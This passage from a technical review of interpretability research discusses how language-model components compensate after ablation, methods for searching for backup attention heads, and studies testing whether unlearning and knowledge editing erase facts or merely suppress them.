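The researchers tested 81 components that come after the core, mostly single neurons but also some single directions in which an attention head or MLP layer writes. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This test doesn't check whether the response is linear, so saying that 68 of 81 "follow the law" slightly overstates the result.

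As a better test of the line, the researchers ran two more doses, +½ and −½, after fixing the fits. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at these doses, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. But both doses lie between doses used in the fit, and interpolating linearly between the neighbouring measurements predicted the results better than the line did, so there is some real curvature. The results show that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly linear.

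The network's weights partly predict which components will respond. The more closely the direction in which the core writes matches the directions from which a later component reads, the steeper that component's slope tends to be, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model. The match doesn't indicate the slope's sign, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as it does with the slope.

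Two controls make an artefact less likely. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons the researchers checked, and the same components also responded in the base models, before instruction tuning. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of normalisation's share is larger, but the two results are compatible because a deletion tends to shorten the final vector and a swap may not.

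The researchers certify the law only for doses between −1 and +1, where the core's activation stays between values that it naturally takes. Beyond a full swap, most responses level off. The tests also cover only one kind of question at one answer position, and only components with a legible label, which strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" or "fake". The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about networks in general, and a backup without such a label would not have been among the 81. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that its results do not rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

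### Why a straight line does not settle it

The researchers expect a reserve route's activity to stay flat until the core's signal falls to some threshold, then rise. Their measurements largely rule out such an abrupt switch. However, a reserve could also compensate in proportion to the drop in the core's signal.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a formula for a perfectly dormant backup, in which the output is

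$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the primary is present and 0 if it is not, and $b$ is 1 unless someone ablates the backup. At these two values of $q$, the formula gives the same results as the toy backup network described earlier. As the primary's signal weakens and $q$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution, $1-q$, rises linearly. Judged by its slope, this backup is a counterweight, even though it can produce the whole behaviour alone.

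The own term is therefore at least as important as the slope. Three of the paper's 52 counterweights show how much they can differ. These figures come from the fitted lines, averaged over true and false statements:

| Component | Core intact | Core neutral | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, neuron in layer 27 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, neuron in layer 24 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Mistral, one direction of a head in layer 22 | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.39 |

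The Qwen neuron opposes the verdict at every dose in the table, so its contribution rises only because it opposes the verdict less. The Mistral neuron contributes nothing in the intact model and supports the verdict once the core is neutral, as a reserve route would. The Mistral head direction already supports the verdict in the intact model and supports it more as the core weakens, so it belongs to a second route that was active from the start.

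Of the 52 counterweights, 19 have a positive own term. That term is below 0.02 in 16 of the 19, so most of the large responses in this study are probably released opposition. But "counterweight" describes only how a component responds to the core, and some counterweights also help produce the answer.

### The backup heads again

The same method gives mixed results on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The researchers used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and formed pairs by swapping the two names. Seven of the ten known circuit heads in later layers, where heads can respond, had reliable, nearly linear responses, all with negative slopes.

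Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, and the next largest was −0.127. Head 10.7 accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the ten slopes. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. The last of the ten, head 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when the researchers changed head 10.7 along with the core.

They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. This is convincing for head 10.7, where it agrees with the earlier work on copy suppression, but less convincing for the backup name movers.

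Some of the evidence for a hand-off in *Conditional Co-Ablation* fits either account. The backups' effects grow gradually, as they would with both a proportional reserve and a counterweight. The extra damage from freezing the backups doesn't distinguish the two either, because a frozen counterweight would keep opposing the answer at full strength.

Removing the backups as well as the name movers lowered the logit difference much further than removing the name movers alone, whereas removing components that merely opposed the answer would have raised it. As a group, the backups therefore help to produce the answer, and they already did so to some extent in the intact model. Their ablation effects also grew more than those of most other heads under zero, mean and resample ablation, so the compensation doesn't depend on the choice of ablation method.

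The two papers largely describe the same heads, and the dose experiment adds detail about how those heads respond. A backup head can have a positive own term and a negative slope, which means that it produces the answer and the name movers reduce its contribution.

The dose experiment may also miss part of the backups' response. The slopes of the seven heads listed there as backups add up to only 0.32, while zero ablation of all three name movers raised the eight backups' direct contribution by 1.113. The comparison is rough because the measures and interventions differ, but the gap is large. Head 10.6 has a slope of only −0.012, yet its direct contribution tripled under zero ablation.

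One possible reason is that a dose of 0 removes only the difference between the two prompts and leaves in place whatever a name mover writes regardless of which name it copies. If the backups respond to a general signal that the copying is done, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, that signal could survive at every dose between −1 and +1. This would fit the earlier finding that most backups hardly reacted when researchers removed the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output. This explanation is unlikely to be complete, because mean ablation probably also preserves some of the shared output, yet the backups still took over in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

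### Why the difference matters for removal

A claim that a capability was removed has to account for any reserve route, because that route can produce the behaviour. A counterweight that opposes the behaviour less after an ablation need not be a second copy of anything. If the behaviour survives and the only components that changed are counterweights that still oppose it, something else must be producing it, and researchers still have to find it.

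Confusing backups with counterweights could also make an edit counterproductive. If someone deleted every component whose contribution rose after the first ablation, they would delete counterweights along with backups, and whatever remained of the behaviour would become stronger.

The true-or-false experiments show that finding the core and its counterweights is not enough. Even at a dose of −1, with the core signalling the wrong verdict, the average margin still favoured the right one in all four models, so other routes must have outweighed the core. The researchers also conjecture that released counterweights help explain why unlearned behaviour can be easy to relearn, but they report no test of this.

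### An experiment to tell them apart

A suitable experiment would combine the dose axis with a full ablation:

1. Reduce the primary's signal from intact to neutral in many small steps, then scale down its remaining output to zero.
2. Measure the candidate's contribution at each step with the nested intervention.
3. With the primary gone, ablate the candidate as well.
4. Save the candidate's output from the run without the primary, and patch it into a corrupted run in which the behaviour is absent.

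| Measurement | Released counterweight | Reserve route |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact network | Negative | About zero |
| Contribution once the primary is gone | Less negative, or zero | Positive |
| Ablating the candidate after the primary | Behaviour unchanged or stronger | Behaviour weaker |
| Patching its saved output into the corrupted run | No recovery | At least partial recovery |

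A sudden rise in the first stage would suggest that ablation switches compensation on, while a straight line would fit either account. The second stage covers the shared output that the dose axis does not cover. Some candidates will give mixed results, like the head direction in Mistral that was already contributing before the core was ablated.

Other components can cause the last two measurements to miss a real reserve. When researchers ablate the reserve, a third route might hide the loss, and a reserve that depends on later components might restore nothing in the corrupted run. A clear positive result in either measurement is therefore stronger evidence for a reserve than a null result is against one. Even with a positive result, the candidate may only be passing on an answer computed earlier in the network, and deleting it would leave that source intact for other components to use.

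## Searching for backups by removing components together

Testing all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of attention heads in GPT-2 small would be feasible. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating each head once on 48 prompts took 2.9 seconds. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take about three and a half minutes, and all the triples less than three hours. But the name movers and their documented backups total eleven heads, and testing all of the roughly nine quadrillion sets of eleven would take about six million years.

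Searching over connections is harder still. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 connections between the components of Pythia-410M, or 3.2 billion pairs of connections. Any practical method therefore tests only a tiny share of the possible sets, and which backups it can find depends on how it picks those sets.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation starts from a primary set $S$, the components that a researcher already knows to produce the behaviour. In the Mary-and-John task, these are the three name movers. The method then looks for heads that matter more once the primary set is gone:

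1. Ablate each remaining head alone in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the whole primary set together.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head again and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3, and rank the heads by the difference.

If $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating the set $M$, the score of a head $u$ is

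$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Subtracting the mean $\bar v$ is necessary because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head whose ablation has the same effect before and after the removal gets a score of zero, however important it is.

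The second round of ablations is needed because measurements in the intact model may not detect a backup. With a perfectly dormant backup, the output is $q + (1-q)\,b$. While the primary is present, $q = 1$, so the output is 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$, which is $1 - q$, is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant component, so if it also has the same activation, any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must rate the two alike. Once the primary is ablated, $q = 0$ and the output equals $b$. Ablating the backup now turns the output off, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

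The growth in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all terms in the Möbius decomposition that link the head to members of $S$. The method measures this sum directly. With 141 candidates and three name movers, it needs 283 runs besides the intact one. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately takes 567 runs and misses the higher-order terms.

The sum leaves out interactions among the candidates. If two backups are each enough on their own, ablating only one of them after the removal changes nothing, so both score zero and the search misses them. Backups that each supply part of the lost signal are easier to find.

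The score also ignores direction, so a head that opposes the right answer more strongly after the removal can rank as high as one that supports it. For each of the eight documented backups, less than 1% of the measured effect lies along the direction that separates the two names. A high score therefore identifies only a candidate, and tests on the behaviour itself are needed to show what the head does.

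### Recovering the known backups

The researchers checked whether the ranking put the eight documented backups near the top. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking of the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
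| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal, since ranking heads only by their effect afterward also picks out heads that were already important. Even so, the top eight heads include only four of the documented backups, and the top twenty include six, so deleting all twenty would still leave two known backups in place.

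To test whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to expose the same backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these sets in place of the name movers, the AUC averaged only 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

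The evaluation could also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the same name movers. The researchers therefore built a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of them documented backups, and conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983. The other two, heads 11.1 and 11.6, also contributed more after the removal, so the original list of eight is probably incomplete.

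The second list also shows that the intact model contains clues to its backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers identifies the documented backups with an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers a perfectly dormant backup and scores computed from each component alone. But the first ranking requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing how they work.

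### Whether the recovered heads do the compensating

The researchers repeated the freezing test on the eight top-ranked heads, preventing them from responding to the loss of the name movers. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But freezing the eight heads picked by the best gradient-based score lowered it by 1.36, and none of those heads is a documented backup. A large drop therefore shows that the frozen heads matter after the name movers are removed, but not that they are backups.

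A second test checked whether adding the recovered heads makes a circuit respond to damage as the full model does. Removing the name movers reduces the logit difference, and a circuit's incompleteness is the gap between its reduction and the full model's. Incompleteness was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 after adding the eight top-ranked heads, 0.50 after adding random heads and 0.30 after adding the documented backups. Adding heads chosen only for their large effect after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18. Only one of those heads is a documented backup, so this test isn't specific to backups either.

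With the top eight heads deleted along with the name movers, the model still solved the task 78% of the time, compared with 71% after deletion of the documented backups. Deleting the heads ranked ninth to sixteenth instead lowered accuracy to 55%, but changed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more than deleting the top eight did. Conditional co-ablation found heads that take part in the compensation, but it did not find a cut set, meaning a set of heads whose deletion would remove the capability.

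The researchers also tried eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a block of random tokens when it appeared a second time, and the primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. Removing these along with the ten other heads ranked highest did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing them along with ten random heads. However, ranking heads by single ablation found more damaging sets in three of the eight models, and the best gradient-based score did slightly better on average. The results show that the method finds important heads in other models, but not that these heads are backups, because nobody has an independent list of backups for those models.

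Another check compared the scores with how much each head actually compensated, across four types of primary set in GPT-2 small. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of 12 cases.

The main limit is that the analyst must already know at least part of the primary set. One of the three name movers is enough to reach an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out name movers. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. After an ablation, researchers at least know which components they removed, but an unlearning method that changes weights throughout the network leaves no such list. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* offers another starting point by finding groups of related heads from the weights alone, though these groups still need to be tested by ablation.

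### Searching again after deleting the first circuit

Researchers can also delete the first circuit they find and repeat the whole search. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B to study how the models distinguish people from things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm".

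They scored each prompt by the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. A circuit's faithfulness was the share of the difference in score between the two prompts that its connections restored. For each model, they deleted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% and searched the remaining connections for another circuit. The best one they found restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best new circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

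This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that is already active, but weaker evidence against a dormant backup. Punzo and colleagues measure faithfulness by denoising, which cannot reveal a backup that is inactive on the clean prompt.

A backup could also go undetected if it shares an early step with the main route. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important in these circuits. If the main route and a backup both receive the verb through that connection, deleting it disables both. The behaviour would then stop, but the rest of the backup would remain in the network, and further training might give it another source of input.

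The result also depends on the prompts. Punzo and colleagues tested their original circuits on sentences with a different structure that called for names instead of common nouns. The full models preferred the right kind of name in 84% to 94% of cases, but the circuits did so in only 5% to 52%. Other parts of the network must therefore help with this closely related task. Punzo and colleagues say that their search does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would appear with other data or another objective.

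### Testing every subset of a small group

Researchers can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, while twenty have more than a million. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all subsets of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. Yavuz gave 12 selected neurons the activations they have on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the model then preferred "Simba". This kind of change occurred in 28 of 32 cases, and never with 12 random neurons.

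The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, removing four neurons was enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 20 of the 28 cases, no single neuron was enough, so a search that tested neurons one at a time and counted only changed answers would have found nothing in those cases.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. For the original answer, this is closer to the opposite of redundancy, because if "Scar" had two independent routes, disrupting one would leave the answer in place. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure. They appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

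The interactions between neurons were also weak. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect clearly different from the sum of their individual effects. On average, subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members' effects, whereas backups would make the joint effect larger than the sum. But Yavuz had selected neurons that seemed to matter individually, which would have excluded perfect duplicates. An exhaustive search can rule out redundancy only within the group of neurons it covers.

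In another of Yavuz's experiments, the effect of ablating neurons depended on the values that replaced their activations. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The zero ablation had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, not knowledge of a particular capital.

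### Comparing a group with its members

Comparing the ablation of a whole group with the ablation of each member takes far fewer runs. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues did this in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They then ablated the attention heads that help the model answer "red" from memory, and counted how often the answer changed to the colour in the picture.

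| Model | Heads in group | Answers changed by ablating the group | Answers changed by the strongest single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the changes that the group of heads produced could not be reproduced by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Lietzow and colleagues treat these as rates of compensation and conclude that redundancy depends on the architecture.

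The figures show how badly single ablations can understate a group's effect, but they don't measure how often heads back each other up. If 21 heads each add a little to the answer, removing one will seldom change it, even if no other head responds to the loss. Single ablations reduced the remembered answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads were already contributing. Measuring redundancy would require comparing the group's effect on the logits with the sum of the heads' separate effects, because counting changed answers cannot distinguish redundancy from a large initial lead.

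### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who delete "the circuit" for a behaviour assume that there is only one. Li and Subramani ran two gradient-based search methods on the same tasks, and the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. When they used one of the methods on two different tasks, the circuits shared 56%. A second search with the same method may therefore miss a circuit that another method would find.

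Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches under the same conditions. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for some words also helped with other words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that each search returns one of many equivalent circuits. They also cite Méloux and colleagues, who listed every possible explanation of small networks trained on logical functions and found that the number of valid ones grew dramatically with network size.

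A network can have many valid circuits for a task without having many independent routes, because circuits that differ in their minor connections can still depend on the same core. When Makou and colleagues chose the settings for their searches, they checked that deleting the selected circuits lowered accuracy on the copying task to zero, which is evidence against a strong backup elsewhere.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes circuits for the same task that work equally well but hardly overlap. Even when a circuit for the Mary-and-John task has only three connections, the model can do without any one of its components. This makes removal harder, because researchers have to break each circuit, whereas deleting a shared core might be enough to stop the behaviour.

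### How common is redundancy?

One objection to these searches is that strong redundancy is too rare to justify them. Punzo and colleagues found no second circuit, and Yavuz found few interactions. Redundancy is also uneven. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews a study of a six-layer translation model in which removing any one of 17 heads did substantial damage, while the other 31 mattered less. Those 17 cannot have had complete backups, at least for translation as a whole.

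The same review cites a finding that 70% to 90% of the attention heads in BERT, an older language model, can be removed with little loss. The remaining heads are therefore enough for the tasks tested, but some of the removed heads may be dormant backups, which can also be removed with little loss as long as the primary works. Testing for such backups would require removing the critical heads and checking whether any of the others take over.

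Current evidence doesn't show how common backups are in general. The best-documented ones are for one task in a small model from 2019, and the other studies measure different things, such as changed answers and overlap between circuits. Some behaviours probably have strong backups and others almost none, so researchers need to check for backups of each capability they want to remove.

A failed search shows only that this method found nothing at this granularity. Searching over whole heads can miss a backup made of MLP neurons, and a backup's effect can be too small to detect. In a simulation with 100 planted backups, conditional co-ablation's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63 as measurement noise increased.

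## Knowledge that survives unlearning and editing

Ablation deletes components a researcher has chosen, whereas unlearning and editing adjust weights until the output changes, often without anyone knowing which weights hold the knowledge. The old knowledge can survive if the adjustment changes only one of several places that store it or routes by which it reaches the output, or if the adjustment blocks the answer but leaves the knowledge in place.

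### Missed routes and added preventers

Suppose that a model holds a fact in one place, $K$. It reads the fact out by route $R_1$ when it completes a sentence and by route $R_2$ when it answers a multiple-choice question:

$$Y_1 = K \wedge R_1 \qquad\qquad Y_2 = K \wedge R_2$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Disabling $R_1$ stops the completions but not the multiple-choice answers. If the fact has two stores and either is enough, the network has an OR gate, and editing one store leaves the answer in place wherever the other is active.

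A preventer works differently. Let $S$ be an inhibitor that unlearning has added, and let $\neg$ mean "not":

$$Y = K \wedge \neg S$$

| State of the network | K | S | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inhibitor added | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inhibitor weakened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge deleted | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

$K$ is 1 in the first three rows, so adding the inhibitor removes the behaviour but leaves the knowledge intact. Turning $S$ off brings the answer back, whether by further training, an ablation or a prompt that doesn't activate $S$. Ablating the components that carry $K$ would change nothing while $S$ is on, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that those components no longer matter.

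A graded version suggests why training might produce a preventer. If the answer's score is $k - s$, lowering $k$ and raising $s$ by the same amount have the same effect on a loss that depends only on the score. Many unlearning methods also penalise damage to the retain set, the material the model should keep. If the components behind $k$ do other work, changing them can incur a large penalty, whereas an inhibitor active only on the forget set incurs almost none.

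One inhibitor can also hide many facts:

$$Y_i = K_i \wedge \neg S$$

Retraining the model on fact 1 may then weaken $S$ and bring back fact 2, which was not in the retraining data. If unlearning had deleted $K_2$, retraining on an unrelated fact could not restore it.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

One way to avoid missing a place where a fact is stored is to locate it first and edit there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They add random noise to the subject of "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the clean output of a few adjacent MLP layers at a time, and the layers that raise the probability again supposedly store the fact.

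One study compared causal tracing results at each layer with the success of edits there, using 652 facts that the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. The edits used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace (correlation −0.13).

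These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was very little variance for tracing to explain. But the result was similar with other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained much less, and with edits that only lowered the probability of the true answer. In all these variants, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

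Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This puzzles them because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream should matter. If they are right, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer stored the old fact or that the old fact is gone.

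### Editing the lookup instead of the read-out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, chose which components to edit based on what each one does. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first add the sport to the representation of the athlete's name. Later attention heads and MLP layers read it out and turn it into an answer. The researchers expected causal tracing, which measures only effects on the output, to favour the read-out components because every answer passes through them.

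They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, and changed the same number of weights whether they edited the lookup layers or the components that causal tracing selected. Three tests separated the two kinds of edit:

- On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere.
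- After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited at the traced components recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts about the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%.
- Probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, still found the old sport almost 100% of the time in the early layers after edits at the traced components. They found it least often after lookup edits.

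One would expect this pattern if the output-based edits had disabled one way of retrieving the knowledge but left the stored knowledge intact. But the retraining evidence comes from only one task. When all the basketball players were in the forget set, retraining on half of them let a model guess the rest. With a broader set of facts, no edited model recovered anything, regardless of where the edit was made.

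The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues also found that using causal tracing to choose where to edit often worked no better than updating the whole model. The earlier study measured whether the output changed, and the location of an edit may have little effect on that even though it strongly affects whether the old fact remains.

### The same fact in seven languages

Languages provide natural alternative routes, since a model that has stopped answering in English may still answer in Hindi. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, applied RMU to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and kept all the others frozen. They trained it to forget high-school chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, then tested it in those languages and in German, French, Hindi and Italian. The retain set was history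 and law. Average accuracy over the seven languages was:

| Edited layer (of 32) | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

At layer 2, the edit damaged everything in the languages outside the training set. In Italian, for example, accuracy on history and law fell from 62% to 0%. At layer 30, the edit missed the knowledge even in English, presumably because earlier layers had already retrieved it. In the middle layers, where sentences with the same meaning have similar representations in different languages, one edit worked in all seven languages.

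The dependence on depth is real but less general than this table suggests. With SimNPO, a method related to NPO, editing an early layer worked almost as well as editing layer 9. In Qwen-2.5-7B, editing the best layer still left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%. BLOOM-7b1 did so badly on history and law to begin with that its results show little about damage.

Li and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer edits remove the knowledge. Their internal evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token probabilities as if they were the final ones. For chemistry questions in English, the probability of the correct answer fell from 29.4% to 1.5%. But the logit lens can detect only information that is already in the form of an output token, and the main text reports no retraining test. The other 31 layers are unchanged, so anything stored in their weights is still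 there.

The accuracy scores also cast doubt on whether unlearning removed the knowledge. Before the researchers trained the model on the test subjects, it answered 12% of the English chemistry questions correctly. After training and then unlearning, it answered only 0% to 2% correctly. This drop below the original score suggests that unlearning interfered with the model's answering rather than simply removing what it had learned.

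### Neurons that hide the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for preventers directly. They scored each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ to the question $x$. "Neuron" here means any single value in an attention or MLP vector. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it opposes it. Erasing knowledge should shrink the positive scores, while hiding it should make negative scores larger.

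Most standard unlearning methods, applied to Llama-3.2 3B with facts about celebrities as the forget set, increased opposition to those facts much more than they reduced support for them. The neurons that acquire this opposing role are called "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, support fell only in the last layers. The new opposition was mainly in the queries and keys of the attention heads, which determine which tokens a head attends to. An inhibitor there could stop a head from retrieving a fact without changing the stored fact.

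In the preventer equation, $Y = K(1-S)$, the score for $K$ is $K(1-S)$. This score drops from 1 to 0 when $S$ turns on, even though $K$ has not changed. A score that stays positive after unlearning is therefore good evidence that the knowledge survives, but a drop in the score does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

To see what happens without the inhibitors, Yang and colleagues modified the gradient difference method by adding a penalty that keeps the negative scores near their previous values during unlearning. They retrained the unlearned models on a small part of the forget set, or on harmless instructions unrelated to it, and tested them on the remaining forgotten facts. All the models scored 0% on these facts before retraining.

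| Method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% of the forget set | After harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| Gradient difference with inhibitors held down | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Forgetting from gradient difference was much more durable when the penalty held the inhibitors down, which supports the preventer account. The exact percentages deserve less weight because the forget set had only about 33 questions. Each had three options, so guessing would give 33%, and scores below that in the table are no sign of recall. Forgetting from NPO was nearly as durable without any penalty. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, retraining on 10% of the forget set raised the score by 26 points without the penalty and by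 14 with it, so some knowledge probably survived there too.

The logit lens gave a further sign that knowledge was hidden. Between the right answer and a random wrong one, the middle-to-late layers of the gradient-difference model favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time. Chance is 50%, and scoring far below it requires information about which answer is right. With the penalty, the score was close to 50%.

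These experiments prevented the inhibitors from forming. A more direct test would be to ablate the inhibitors in a model after unlearning and check whether the answers return.

### Training on some facts and testing the rest

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the clearest early test for hidden knowledge, and the test does not require finding any neurons. The paper defines removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. Under this definition, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

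Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they approximated it:

1. Collect facts that one cannot infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining facts give no information about the test facts, so correct answers about them must come from knowledge already in the weights. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

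The recovery rate for knowledge that Llama 3 8B had acquired in pretraining was at least 88% for every method tested (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers). The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing alone would keep the rate well above zero, but at 88%, most of the knowledge was still there. The retain set, which protects other skills during unlearning, does not fully explain this, since the facts often came back even after unlearning without one.

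For invented birthdays, however, which the model had just learned by fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing, while the rate after RMU stayed high. An unlearning method can therefore look much better on recently taught facts than on pretrained ones. The same caution applies to the multilingual results above, because that model had also just been trained on the material.

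Deeb and Roger also built a model in which the knowledge was certain to survive unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. Unlearning could not have changed the store $K$ in the frozen layers, so the later layers must have suppressed the answers.

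The method relies on an inhibitor that many facts share. If each fact had its own,

$$Y_i = K_i \wedge \neg S_i$$

retraining on fact 1 would weaken $S_1$ and leave $S_2$ in place. The test facts would stay hidden and the model would pass. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit. They also note that the design does not suit skills such as programming, because nobody can divide coding into parts that reveal nothing about one another. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence of suppression, and a low one is weaker evidence of removal.

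### What the inhibitor responds to

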